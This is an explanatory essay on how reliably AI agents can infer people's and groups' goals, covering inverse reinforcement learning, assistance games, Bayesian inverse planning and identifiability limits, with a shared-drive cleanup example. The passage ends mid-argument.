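# How reliably an AI agent can infer the goals of people and groups

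## Stated, implicit and collective goals, and what reliable inference would mean

Goal inference means working out what someone wants from incomplete evidence, such as their words, choices, corrections and circumstances. AI agents need to do this because they carry out tasks, such as moving files, sending messages or making payments, based on requests that rarely include everything the person cares about.

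Suppose a member of a five-person team tells an agent to "free up space" on the team's shared drive. The drive holds finished projects, duplicate downloads, a few hundred gigabytes of raw video and two projects the team is still working on. She has not said that the active projects must stay. Her colleagues disagree about much of the rest. The video editor wants to keep the raw footage, the designer wants to delete it, and the bookkeeper wants every invoice from the past seven years left alone.

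Her *stated goal* is what she asked for, more free space. She also has an *implicit goal*, which she wants from the task but has not stated: that the active projects survive. The *inferred goal* is the agent's hypothesis about what she or the team wants, and it may be wrong. A *collective goal* is one that someone ascribes to the group, either because its members share it (all five want the active projects intact) or because a rule combines their differing goals (for example, a majority vote on the footage).

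*Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) uses a similar example to test language-model agents on simulated phone tasks. The user says "Delete old documents to free up space" and expects the agent to keep active projects and files without a backup, but doesn't say so. An agent that deletes the largest old files has followed the literal instruction and may have destroyed irreplaceable work.

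*Goal Alignment* (Mechergui and Sreedharan, 2023) defines this gap formally. It treats a goal as a list of facts that must hold when the task is over. The person states a list G, but her full goal is a longer list G\* that contains G. Her statement is misaligned if at least one sequence of actions open to the agent makes everything on G true but leaves something on G\* false. One such sequence is enough, so nearly every everyday request is misaligned in this sense. For example, an agent asked to free up disk space could do so by wiping the whole drive. The definition therefore doesn't separate careful requests from careless ones, but it does show that many plans can satisfy a request as worded, and that the agent needs a basis for choosing among them.

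Inferring the team's goal poses a further difficulty, which better evidence does not remove. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, cite a result from welfare economics that people's assessments of their own utility do not by themselves yield a coherent measure of what is good for all of them. Somebody has to make a collective judgement about which values to pursue, and some members' values will lose out. An agent could know exactly what each colleague wants done with the footage and still have no collective goal to infer until the team adopts a rule for combining their preferences, or the agent assumes one. The agent could instead consider only the wishes of the woman who typed the request. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) treats it as an open question whether an assistant should align with its user alone or also with others whom its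 actions affect. In the drive example, an agent that served only the user would not have to resolve the team's disagreement, but it would probably delete the editor's footage.

### Why people leave goals unsaid

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare instructions to AI systems with commercial contracts and argue that both normally leave things out, so an incomplete request is not necessarily a careless one. An agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 looks complete, yet neither party means it to apply if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten. Nobody can foresee every contingency, and writing down even the foreseeable ones takes more effort than it is worth. People leave things out for different reasons, and the reason affects what the agent can do about the omission.

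Some goals seem too obvious to say. *Inferring the Unspoken* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) takes from the philosopher Paul Grice the idea that speakers leave out whatever they expect the listener to supply. In Mechergui and Sreedharan's example, a person who asks a robot for a cup of tea doesn't add that it should use water, because nobody imagines making tea without it. For the same reason, asking "Is that all you want?" would reveal little, since the person would sincerely answer yes.

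People may also leave a goal unstated because they have a false belief about the situation. Sikes and Sreedharan (2026), in *Do You Even Know What I Want?*, describe a bank customer who asks a chatbot to pay the rent, expecting it to schedule a credit-card payment for the end of the month. The chatbot pays at once from the current account and triggers overdraft fees. On the shared drive, the team member may believe that deleted files sit in a recycle bin for thirty days, when the agent's delete command is permanent. If she were right, her request would be fairly safe. Anything else she tells the agent will reflect the same mistake, so the agent has to infer both her goal and what she believes about the situation. It can do this at least in part. In the tea example, the user supplies a plan in which the robot climbs a ladder to fetch the good leaves. The robot can't climb, but it can work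 out that the user expected the plan to end with a cup of tea made from good leaves and a ladder standing by the cupboard. It still has to determine which of those outcomes she cared about.

People also have goals that they cannot put into words. Contract theorists recognise that parties leave out some terms because no unambiguous description exists, and household and office habits are full of such terms. The evidence for these goals is in people's behaviour. Xu and colleagues gave models a few demonstrations of how a user does things, then an instruction that left the user's preference open. Every language model they tested satisfied the literal instruction over 95% of the time. On rules about where and how to handle objects, the strongest models planned almost without error when they were told the preference, but did much worse when they had to infer it. An agent can also find evidence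 in the state in which people leave things. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (2019) starts with the example of a fragile vase in the middle of a room. If the vase is still whole although people cross the room every day, they have presumably been taking care to avoid it. Similarly, if someone has renamed, sorted and backed up a folder by hand, the agent can infer that they probably want to keep it that way.

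Finally, the person may not have formed the goal yet. *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025) draws on cognitive science research suggesting that people form many preferences while being asked about them. In the paper's example, a shopper starts with "buy cake ingredients" and only later settles on a dairy-free vanilla cake for twelve. Similarly, the team member may have no view on the raw footage until she sees that it fills half the drive. Until then, the agent has no existing answer to infer, and asking her will partly create one.

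### Reward functions, policies and beliefs

Most formal work on goal inference uses a small set of tools. A *reward function* represents a goal by giving a numerical score to states of the world or to actions. For example, a half-empty drive with the active projects intact would score high, and one without them would score very low. A *policy* is a rule that specifies what someone does in each situation. A *belief over goals* is the set of probabilities an agent gives to the possible goals. The agent updates these using *Bayes' rule*, multiplying the probability of each goal by the probability of the evidence if that were the goal, then rescaling the results so that they add up to one.

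Invented numbers can illustrate the drive example. The agent considers three goals: (A) delete whatever takes the most room, (B) delete old material but leave active projects alone, and (C) move things to cheaper storage and delete nothing. It initially gives them probabilities of 20%, 60% and 20%. It then sees in the drive's log that last month the team member moved a finished project to an archive disk when she could have deleted it. The agent would expect that with probability 0.1 under A, 0.3 under B and 0.8 under C. Multiplying these by the initial probabilities gives 0.02, 0.18 and 0.16, which rescale to about 6%, 50% and 44%. B is still the most likely goal, but its lead over C has shrunk from 40 percentage points to about 6, and an agent that stored only its top guess would lose that information.

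The figures 0.1, 0.3 and 0.8 came from an assumption about how people with each goal behave. AIhub's *understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (2023) explains that inferring any reward function from a policy requires such an assumption, and that the quality of the inference depends heavily on it.

The problem entered computer science under the name *inverse reinforcement learning*. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and looks for a policy that scores well on it. Stuart Russell proposed the reverse in 1998, and *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) gave the first algorithms, which take observed behaviour, assume it is optimal, and find a reward function that it optimises. Ng and Russell wanted to teach machines skills by demonstration and to discover what natural systems such as animals are optimising.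 They also found that a large set of reward functions fits the same behaviour, a problem they called degeneracy. For example, a reward of zero everywhere fits any behaviour. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch) notes that Russell had already described the problem as ill-posed in 1998. Ng and Russell chose among the candidates with a heuristic, preferring rewards under which the observed policy scores much higher than the alternatives, but choosing a heuristic does not resolve the underlying ambiguity.

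### The assistance game

Inverse reinforcement learning treats the agent as an observer. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) considered this the wrong setup for a helper and proposed a model that researchers now call an *assistance game*. A human and a robot act in the same world. A parameter θ, drawn at random at the start, determines the reward function. The human knows θ, but the robot has only a prior, a starting set of probabilities for its possible values. At each step, both see the state of the world and act, and each observes the other's action. Both receive the same reward, R(s, a<sub>H</sub>, a<sub>R</sub>; θ), which depends on the state, the human's action, the robot's action and θ.

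The agent is therefore uncertain about the goal by design. A conventional agent receives a reward function and optimises it, whether or not it captures what the person wants. Here the agent's objective is the human's actual reward, which the game does not reveal to it. The agent can raise its expected score by watching the human, and by asking questions where the game allows it, without a separate instruction to be curious or polite. Unlike plain imitation, the model also does not lead a robot to adopt the person's desires as its own. If the robot learns from someone's morning routine that she wants coffee, it should fetch her some rather than start wanting coffee itself. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that the players lose nothing if the robot's behaviour depends only on the current state and its belief about θ, which is a major reason later work concentrates on keeping that belief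 accurate.

The human has a reason to behave differently too. In their office-supplies example, θ is the value of a paperclip and 1 − θ the value of a staple. The human first makes two items in any mix. The robot watches, then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ = 0.52, a slight preference for paperclips. A human acting as if alone makes two paperclips, worth 1.04. If the robot began with all values of θ equally likely and assumes that she maximises her own output, it estimates θ at 0.75 and makes 90 paperclips, worth 46.8 to her. If she had made one of each, her own items would have been worth 1.00, and the robot would have concluded that she is nearly indifferent and made 50 of each, worth 50. She would have lost 0.04 in her own round and gained 3.2 in the robot's. The choice that best informs the robot can therefore differ from the one that maximises her own output, and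 an agent that assumes she is making one kind of choice will misread her if she is making the other.

The model covers only some of the reasons people leave goals unstated. It fits goals that are too obvious to mention or hard to describe, since the human knows θ and the agent can learn it from what she does. It does not fit a person with false beliefs about the drive, because the human in the game sees the true state. It also does not fit a person who has not made up her mind. Ma and colleagues object that the standard game fixes the preference before play begins and draws it from a set listed in advance. The game also has only one human, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention a group with competing objectives only as an interesting extension.

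### Four meanings of "reliable"

Someone who calls an agent's goal inference reliable might mean that its *top guess is right*. Most benchmarks measure this, but the result depends on whether they score parts of the goal or the whole goal. Sikes and Sreedharan gave language models planning problems in which part of the user's goal was missing. In the satellite problems, Qwen3.5-27B identified 74% of the goal conditions but produced the complete list, with nothing extra, in 12% of cases. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter found a similar gap in early 2026. GPT-5.2-pro, the best of their 16 models, met 72.7% of the criteria in an average scenario but met every criterion in 48.3% of scenarios. (They had discarded every scenario that all their trial models passed, so models should do better on ordinary requests.) The stricter count is the relevant one for the shared drive, because an agent that respects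 the invoices and the footage could get most of the goal right and still delete an active project.

Scoring a guess also requires a correct answer to compare it with, and people don't always agree on what an unstated goal is. *AURA* (2026) describes an agent that estimates the unstated need behind a literal question before it uses any tool, and includes 100 such questions labelled by subcategory. On a pilot subset of 25, agreement between the annotators' labels had a kappa of 0.61, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

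Another requirement is that the agent be *well calibrated*, meaning that its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Of the folders it calls dead with 90% confidence, about nine in ten should be dead. An agent whose top guesses are good can still fail this test by claiming 99% confidence every time. An agent can also pass without being much help, if it gives every folder a 60% chance of being dead and 60% of all folders are dead.

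Or one might care only that *acting on the guess costs little*. The measure here is *regret*, the value lost by acting on the inferred goal instead of the true one. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, define it as the expected return of the best policy for the true reward function minus the expected return of the policy that the agent in fact follows. Suppose the agent is 90% confident that a folder is dead, and its 90% is honest. The payoffs, again invented, are these:

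| Action | Folder is dead (90%) | Folder is active (10%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete permanently | 10 | −500 | −41 |
| Move to cheaper storage | 8 | 8 | 8 |

An agent that deletes folders based on its top guess is right nine times in ten and perfectly calibrated, but its average regret is 50.8 because deleting the one folder in ten that is active does so much harm. An agent that moves every folder instead has an average regret of 1.8. Its regret would be the same even if its top guess were that every folder is active, which is wrong nine times in ten.

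In the remaining sense, inference is reliable if people can *find a wrong guess and undo it*. Low regret doesn't guarantee this. Suppose the agent frees space by re-encoding the raw footage at slightly lower quality and deleting the originals. The loss is permanent, though perhaps too small to see on a laptop screen. Moving an entire active project to a recycle bin and sending all five colleagues a list of what was moved would have been a far worse guess, but somebody would probably have reversed it the same day. On a shared drive, the person who made the request is often not the one who would notice a mistake. Here, the editor finds that the footage is soft only when opening it months later for a cinema cut, when the originals can no longer be restored.

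## Inferring a goal from what a person does

The shared-drive example used invented probabilities that a person with each goal would archive a finished project. An agent working on a real drive could calculate these probabilities using *Bayesian inverse planning*, which assumes that people plan, more or less sensibly, to get what they want. For each goal it is considering, the agent works out which actions a person with that goal would probably take. It then compares the goals by how likely they make the observed actions. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2005), in *Bayesian models of human action understanding*, described this as inverting a model of how people act, since the model predicts actions from goals and the observer needs to infer goals from actions.

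### The calculation

The agent lists the goals the person might have, predicts what someone with each goal would do, compares the predictions with what she did, and updates its belief over goals by Bayes' rule. For a sequence of actions, the rule becomes:

P(g | a) ∝ P(g) × ∏<sub>t</sub> P(a<sub>t</sub> | s<sub>t</sub>, g)

In this formula, g is one of the possible goals, and a is the sequence of actions the agent has watched. P(g) is the goal's starting probability. The state s<sub>t</sub> is the situation in which the person took action a<sub>t</sub>, including where she stood and what was in her way. P(a<sub>t</sub> | s<sub>t</sub>, g) is the probability that someone with goal g would take that action in that state. The sign ∏<sub>t</sub> means multiplying these probabilities over all the actions, and ∝ ("is proportional to") means the results still need rescaling.

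The formula needs a behavioural model to supply P(a<sub>t</sub> | s<sub>t</sub>, g). Most of the work described below uses the *Boltzmann-rational* model, in which a person chooses better actions more often than worse ones:

P(a | s, g) ∝ exp(β Q<sub>g</sub>(s, a))

In this second formula, Q<sub>g</sub>(s, a) is the value of taking a single action a in state s and then pursuing goal g as well as possible. In a maze where every step counts equally, it can be minus the number of steps that remain. exp raises e, about 2.718, to the power in brackets. The agent divides each result by the total for all the actions the person could have taken, which turns the results into probabilities, so the probability of an action also depends on the alternatives. β describes how consistently the person picks the better action. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and at very high β she almost always chooses the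 best action.

Psychologists and economists used this rule to model human choice long before roboticists did. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) gives one justification for it. Suppose the agent assumes only that a person's choices fall short of the best available by a certain amount on average. Of all the sets of choice probabilities that fit this assumption, the one given by the Boltzmann rule adds the least to it. A larger average shortfall corresponds to a lower β. The rule is therefore a reasonable default when the agent knows little about someone, but this justification is not evidence that people choose this way.

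Suppose a woman stands in an office corridor, with the kitchen (goal A) four steps to her left and the printer room (goal B) four steps to her right. The agent considers the two goals equally likely and assumes β = 1. She takes one step left, which puts her three steps from A and five from B. A step right would have put her five steps from A and three from B. Someone heading for A would step left with probability e<sup>−3</sup> / (e<sup>−3</sup> + e<sup>−5</sup>), about 0.88, and someone heading for B would step left with probability 0.12. Since the goals started out equally likely, A now has a probability of 0.88. A second step left has the same likelihoods, because it also takes her one step nearer to A and one step further from B. Multiplying the likelihoods of the two steps gives about 0.78 for A and 0.014 for B, which rescale to probabilities of 0.98 and 0.02.

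How much the agent learns from a step depends on β. The first step would have raised the probability of A to only 0.73 with β = 0.5, but to 0.98 with β = 2, which took two steps before. The agent cannot see β directly, so it has to assume a value or estimate one from other behaviour.

### When the person is mistaken about the situation

Suppose the woman is new to the building and has mixed up the locations of the two rooms. She thinks a step left leaves 5 steps to A or 3 to B, so if she wanted A, she would take that step with probability 0.12. An agent that knows about her mistake should therefore give A a probability of 0.12 after she steps left, instead of the earlier 0.88.

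Usually the agent doesn't know whether she is mistaken. It can then use *joint inference*, which assigns a probability to every combination of a goal and a belief about the world. The calculation is the same, except that each prediction starts from the situation as the person believes it to be. Suppose the agent thinks there is a 10% chance that she has the rooms swapped:

| Goal | Her belief about the rooms | Probability before | Chance of a step left | Probability after |
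|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Correct | 0.45 | 0.88 | 0.79 |
| A | Swapped | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| B | Correct | 0.45 | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| B | Swapped | 0.05 | 0.88 | 0.09 |

The two rows for A add up to 0.80, less than the 0.88 of an agent that assumes she knows where the rooms are. A second step left raises the total to 0.89, but further steps can't raise it above 0.90. A woman who wants the kitchen and knows where it is takes the same steps as one who wants the printer and has the two rooms mixed up, so the steps can't change the nine-to-one odds between them. The agent can tell the two cases apart only when the woman reaches the kitchen door and either goes in or stops and turns round.

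Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum modelled how people jointly attribute beliefs and desires to others in *Bayesian Theory of Mind* (2011). Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues built an experiment around a person who turns back in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (2017). A student leaves his office to buy lunch from one of three food trucks, Korean, Lebanese or Mexican. The campus has only two parking spots for the trucks. He can see the Korean truck in the near spot, but a building hides the far one. He walks past the Korean truck and round the building, sees the Lebanese truck, and goes back to the Korean truck. People who watched this concluded that he most wanted Mexican food and had expected to find the Mexican truck behind the building, although no Mexican truck appears in the scene.

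A model based only on where he ends up would rank Korean food as his favorite. The joint model also includes what he can see from each point on his path and how that changes his beliefs. He takes extra steps to walk past the Korean truck, which makes sense only if he hoped for something better. He turns back when he sees the Lebanese truck, so it wasn't what he had hoped for.

### Comparisons with human observers

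People infer goals from movement all the time, so their judgements are an obvious benchmark. In *Action understanding as inverse planning*, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) showed participants animations of a small circle, described as an intelligent alien, moving through a simple maze with up to three marked goals. In the first experiment, 16 people watched 99 animations that stopped partway and rated how likely each goal was at that moment. In the second, another 16 people watched longer paths and judged which goal the alien had at an earlier point. In the third, 23 people watched an alien travel to its goal, sometimes apparently with a stop on the way, and predicted its route from a new starting place.

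The researchers tried three versions of inverse planning with different kinds of goals, and a simple heuristic that looked only at the alien's last move. The table gives each one's correlation with people's average ratings, where 1 means that the two rise and fall exactly together and 0 means that they are unrelated:

| Assumption about the goal | Judging partway | Judging in hindsight | Predicting a new route |
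|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed place | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| The goal may change on the way | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| The goal may include a stop on the way | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Heuristic: whatever the last move was towards | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

In the first experiment, the heuristic was almost as good as the best planning model. On most paths, someone is moving towards the place they want to reach, so any sensible method identifies the goal. The two differed on a small group of animations in which a wall had a gap. If the alien walked round the wall even though the gap offered a shorter route to goal B, people concluded early on that B probably wasn't the goal. The heuristic can't do this because it ignores both the routes the alien didn't take and the earlier part of its path.

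None of the three planning models did well in all three columns. The model that allowed the goal to change best matched people's judgments of what the alien wanted at a particular moment, but a goal that might change at any time is a poor guide to the alien's next trip. When people predicted that trip, they seemed to assume a stable goal with a stop on the way. An agent also has to choose which kinds of goals to consider, and the right choice can depend on how it will use the inference.

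The food-truck study tested whether the model needs to include beliefs. Sixteen people watched 73 scenes and rated how much the student wanted each truck and what he had expected to find in the far spot. The joint model's inferences correlated with their ratings at 0.91 for desires and 0.78 for beliefs. The correlations were 0.72 and −0.02 for a version that assumed the student already knew where every truck was. A formula based on movement cues, with ten weights fitted to the ratings, did about as well as the joint model on beliefs (0.77) but much worse on desires (0.62). Of the three, only the joint model matched both sets of ratings well. This matters because an observer who is wrong about what the student expected will also misjudge which truck he prefers.

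In a second experiment, Baker and colleagues hid the food carts from the participants, told them which cart the walker liked best, and asked them to work out from his path alone where each cart stood. Over 19 scenes, the model's answers had a correlation of 0.91 with theirs. An agent on the shared drive could learn in the same way. If the team member opens an old-looking folder and then abandons the deletion she had started, she has probably seen something in it that the agent has not.

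*Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2024) uses a puzzle that requires more planning. A player wants one of four gems, some of them behind locked doors, and has to collect keys of the right colour from closed boxes. The player knows which box holds which key, but the people watching do not. Suppose the player picks up a red key that is needed only for the circular gem, still needs a blue key, and walks past box 1. Observers infer that the player wants the circular gem and doesn't believe that box 1 contains a blue key. With 100 participants and 18 scenes, the model's correlation with human ratings was 0.93 for goals and 0.92 for sentences about the player's beliefs. When the researchers replaced planning with the assumption that the player always moves closer to the gem, the correlations fell to 0.17 and 0.04. That assumption fails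 at the most informative moments, because fetching a key often means walking away from the gem.

The player in that experiment is never wrong about the boxes. A follow-up, *Understanding Epistemic Language with a Language-augmented Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2024), used 20 scenes in which the player might not know where the keys were, or might be confidently mistaken. One set of participants wrote sentences about the player's beliefs. Two more groups, of 94 and 104 people, then rated how likely a selection of such sentences were to be true. The Bayesian model's correlation with these ratings was 0.76, lower than in the earlier experiment, and fell to 0.10 when the player was assumed to know everything. GPT-4o, the best of the language models tested, reached 0.52 when given images, a written account of the player's moves and some sample human ratings. This 2024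 result is weak evidence about current models.

All of these correlations compare a model's inferences with onlookers' judgments, not with the person's actual goal. They suggest that an agent using inverse planning would often reach the same conclusion as a colleague looking over the woman's shoulder, but the colleague could be wrong. The researchers also fitted β and other settings to the ratings they were trying to match, although they used cross-validation in the maze and food-truck studies to guard against overfitting. A high correlation doesn't establish good calibration, since a model could be overconfident in every scene and still rank the scenes as people do.

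The scenes were favourable to the method because the experimenters designed the mazes, the goals were few, and the movers mostly behaved sensibly. In the food-truck study, the researchers excluded 5 of the original 78 scenes from the analysis because a rational student would not have behaved as the one shown did, but an agent on a real drive can't exclude a person's odd behaviour.

### Corrections and cancellations as choices

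Someone who works with an agent also gives it evidence that isn't a path through a maze. She may pick one of two plans it offers, take a folder off its deletion list, or press cancel. Jeon and colleagues show that the Boltzmann rule can cover all of these if the agent treats each as a choice from a set of options. It needs to know what else she could have done, and what each option would have meant for its own behaviour. The paper calls the rule that connects options to behaviour a *grounding function*, ψ, and the formula becomes

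P(c | r, C) ∝ exp(β r(ψ(c)))

where C is the set of options, c is the one she chose, ψ(c) is the course of action it leads to, and r is the reward function that scores courses of action. On the shared drive it might work like this:

| What she does | What else she could have done | What the agent learns from |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration: archives one project herself | Handle the project in any other way | Her way of doing it, against all the others |
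| Comparison: picks the first of two clean-up plans | Pick the second | The first plan against the second |
| Correction: takes a folder off the deletion list | Make any other change, or none | The changed list, against the lists that other changes would have produced |
| Switching off: cancels the deletion halfway | Let it run | Stopping at this point, against finishing the job |

An agent can learn about a person's goal when they cancel a job. Suppose the next folder in line was an active project. Finishing the job would be worth 4 to someone who only wants space and −3 to someone who wants active projects kept, and stopping now would be worth 1 to either. With β = 1, the first person would cancel with probability 0.05 and the second with probability 0.98. If the agent initially considered the two goals equally likely, it should now give the second a probability of 95%. It then has a reason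 to leave active projects alone on the next job too, when nobody may be watching.

This inference depends on the agent correctly identifying the person's options. When the agent asks her to compare two plans, it knows what she chose between, but when she cancels a job, it has to guess. If she stopped the job because she had to close her laptop and catch a train, letting it run was not an option, and the agent should learn nothing about her goal from the cancellation. Jeon and colleagues point out that a wrong guess about these hidden options can make the inference worse. A thumbs-down raises a similar problem. Studies have found that people training machines reward or punish performance relative to what they expected, so the agent should compare what it did with what she expected. A thumbs-down for a decent result may only mean that she had hoped for a better one.

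The agent can combine all these signals because it treats them alike. It multiplies their probabilities, as it did with successive steps in the corridor, provided each signal is independent of the others once the goal is fixed. The kind of signal a person chooses can also be informative. If she cancelled the whole job when she could have taken one folder off the list, the problem was probably bigger than that folder. The agent can also work out which kind of evidence it would learn most from. In the environments Jeon and colleagues tested, demonstrations were best at the start, when the agent knew little, and comparisons became more useful later, for settling details.

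### What the list and the model must contain

Bayes' rule divides all of the probability among the goals on the agent's list, so the agent can't infer a goal that isn't listed. If the woman in the corridor is on her way to a fire exit beyond the kitchen, and the agent has listed only the kitchen and the printer room, it will still be 98% sure of the kitchen after two steps. When she walks past the kitchen door, the agent can explain it only as erratic behavior. Something like this happened in the first maze experiment. The version that allowed only one fixed goal matched people's ratings best at β = 0.5, while the versions with changing goals and intermediate stops did best at 2.0 and 2.5. The fixed-goal version could account for purposeful detours only as noise.

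A longer list of possible goals creates its own difficulties, because any path fits perfectly if the goal is to visit every point along it. A model that considers complicated goals therefore has to give them lower starting probabilities and favor them only when there is enough evidence. Baker and colleagues give the example of someone who sometimes makes a detour on the way home from work. One detour could be chance, but if she passes the same spot when she comes from the doctor's or from a meeting across town, she almost certainly means to stop there.

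The number of combinations also grows quickly once the list includes beliefs. To keep the calculation manageable in the second gem study, Ying and colleagues considered only beliefs that a person could form by spreading three equal units of confidence over the puzzle's possible states. That gives 220 beliefs to combine with each goal when there are 10 possible states, and 171,700 when there are 100. A shared drive has far more than 100 possible states.

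A complete list of possible goals is of little use without a correct model of how consistently the person chooses, how far ahead she plans and what she believes. Both models in the first gem study had the same four goals to choose from, and the one without planning still failed. Jeon and colleagues warn that an agent with a wrong model of the person may infer a worse reward function than a designer could have written by hand. If the newcomer in the corridor wants the printer but has mixed up the two rooms, an agent that assumes she knows the building will be 98% sure after two steps that she wants the kitchen.

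## Why behaviour alone does not settle what a person wants

An AI agent can correct some mistakes about a person's goal by watching her longer, but others will remain however long it watches. Several goals may lead to exactly the same actions. The agent may also be unable to tell a goal that someone pursues well from a different goal that she pursues badly. Even a small error in its model of how people behave can lead it to infer a goal that is very wrong.

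### Different goals with the same behaviour

Suppose the team member deals with old folders on the shared drive in two steps, sorting a folder one day and archiving it the next. She might do this because she wants folders archived or because she likes sorting:

| What she does | Reward if she wants folders archived | Reward if she likes sorting |
|---|---|---|
| Sorts a folder | 0 | 9 |
| Archives a sorted folder | 10 | 0 |
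| Leaves a sorted folder for another day | 0 | −1 |
| Undoes the sorting | 0 | −10 |
| Leaves an unsorted folder for another day | 0 | 0 |

She also values a reward a tenth less for each day she has to wait for it, so her *discount rate*, γ, is 0.9. If she wants folders archived, sorting a folder today and archiving it tomorrow is worth 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9. If she likes sorting, the same plan is worth 9 + 0 = 9. Sorting a folder and never archiving it is worth 0 in both cases, because if she likes sorting, the discounted daily −1s add up to −9 and cancel the 9. Every other plan for an unsorted folder also has the same total under both reward functions. The two reward functions therefore predict the same behaviour, whether she plans perfectly or is only Boltzmann-rational, and an agent could watch her archive a thousand folders without learning which one is right.

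Researchers call this condition, in which even unlimited data leave several goals possible, *partial identifiability*. The two reward functions in the table differ by *potential shaping*:

R<sub>2</sub>(s, a, s′) = R<sub>1</sub>(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here action a takes her from state s to state s′, and Φ gives each state a number, which is 10 if the folder is sorted and 0 if it is unsorted or archived. She gains a state's number when she enters that state and loses the same number when she leaves, so the additions cancel out over a whole plan.

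Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out what different kinds of data leave open when the agent has unlimited data and the right behavioural model. Some of their results are:

| What the agent observes | What it still can't determine |
|---|---|
| All the optimal actions in every state | Anything about the rewards beyond which actions are best |
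| Boltzmann-rational behaviour | Potential shaping, and how an action's average reward divides among its possible outcomes |
| Boltzmann-rational comparisons of whole courses of action | Potential shaping that gives all starting states the same number, and rewards for steps nobody can reach |
| Boltzmann-rational comparisons of fragments of any length | Rewards for impossible steps |
| Error-free comparisons of fragments | Rewards for impossible steps, the scale of the rewards and, in some environments, everything except their order and which ones are zero |

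A person who sometimes makes mistakes can reveal more about her goals than one who never does. If someone always picks the better of two plans, the agent learns which plan she prefers but not by how much. If a Boltzmann-rational person with β = 1 picks the better plan 73% of the time, the agent can work out that it is worth 1 point more to her, and if she picks it 88% of the time, the difference is 2 points. The agent can make this inference only if it knows what form her errors take and sees enough choices to estimate the percentages.

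Whether the remaining ambiguity matters depends on what the agent does with the result. An agent that takes over the team member's folders will sort and then archive them under either reward function, so it doesn't need to know which is right. Skalse and colleagues show that the ambiguity in most kinds of data is similarly harmless if the agent only needs the best policy for the environment it learned in. Error-free comparisons are an exception when outcomes are uncertain. In the earlier deletion example, deleting a dead folder was worth 10, moving any folder 8 and deleting an active one −500. Changing −500 to −5 would leave the ranking the same, but deleting would then average 8.5 and beat moving. An agent that knew only the ranking couldn't tell whether to delete or move a folder.

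The ambiguity can cause harm when the environment changes. Suppose the drive gets a button that archives unsorted folders in one click. Someone who wants folders archived would like it, but it might be useless to someone who likes sorting. The team member's past behaviour can't settle how much she would value the button, because she never had that option.

Even when an action is familiar, a person's behaviour may not reveal how much she values each of its possible outcomes. Suppose the delete command sends 90% of folders to a recycle bin and destroys the other 10%, and a user's behaviour shows that deleting a folder is worth 1 point more to her, on average, than leaving it alone. Recycling and destroying a folder could be worth 1 and 1, 2 and −8, or 0 and 10 respectively, since each pair averages 1 at those probabilities. On a new drive where every deletion is permanent, deleting would therefore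 be worth 1, −8 or 10. Skalse and colleagues proved that even a tiny change in an action's outcome probabilities can cause this problem. Whatever average values one chooses for the affected actions in the new environment, some reward function produces them and still fits the old data perfectly. The proof assumes that rewards can depend on an action's outcome as well as on the action.

Observing a person in several environments reduces the ambiguity about what she wants. If the agent also sees the team member use a laptop on which half of all deletions are permanent, and finds that deleting there is worth 3 points less than leaving a folder alone, only the values 2 and −8 fit both observations. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, among others, have found that behaviour in several tasks leaves less ambiguity. Skalse and colleagues show that two sources together always leave less ambiguity than either alone,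 unless one already contains all the information in the other. They also note that most kinds of data from a single environment leave similar ambiguities. An agent might therefore learn more by seeing her work on the laptop than by asking her to compare plans for the drive she already uses.

### A goal pursued well or a different goal pursued badly

So far the agent has known how the person turns her goals into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann asked what it could infer without that knowledge. They represent a person as a reward function R and a *planner* p, which takes a reward function and returns a policy. The planner contains all her skill, habits and biases. The agent knows her policy π completely, including what she would do in situations that never arise, and tries to find a planner and a reward function such that p(R) = π.

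Their first theorem is that every reward function fits every policy. The proof takes one line: choose the planner that returns π whatever reward function it receives. Preferring simple explanations does not remove the problem either, because some of the simplest pairs are absurd, or *degenerate*. Take a woman who smokes every day:

| Reward function | Planner | What it would mean for the smoker |
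|---|---|---|
| 1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | She wants to smoke and acts well on it |
| −1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | She wants not to smoke and acts perversely |
| 0 for everything | Follows her policy whatever the reward | She wants nothing and acts by rote |

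All three pairs predict her next cigarette with certainty. If an agent starts with probabilities of 60%, 20% and 20% for them, it will have the same probabilities after ten thousand cigarettes, because each observation multiplies all three by 1. New situations don't help as they did in the deletion example, because her policy already covers what she does on holiday or when the price doubles. It also covers what she says, so if she tells the agent that she wants to quit, all three pairs predict that too.

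The potential harm is large. If the agent assumes nothing about the planner, then for any policy it adopts, there is a possible reward function under which its regret is at least half the maximum possible.

A perverse smoker sounds like a far-fetched explanation, and scientists usually deal with far-fetched explanations by preferring simpler ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that produces something. Their argument runs as follows:

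1. Anyone who has a planner and a reward function can get the policy by applying one to the other, which takes very little extra code. So no pair that fits can be much simpler than the policy itself.
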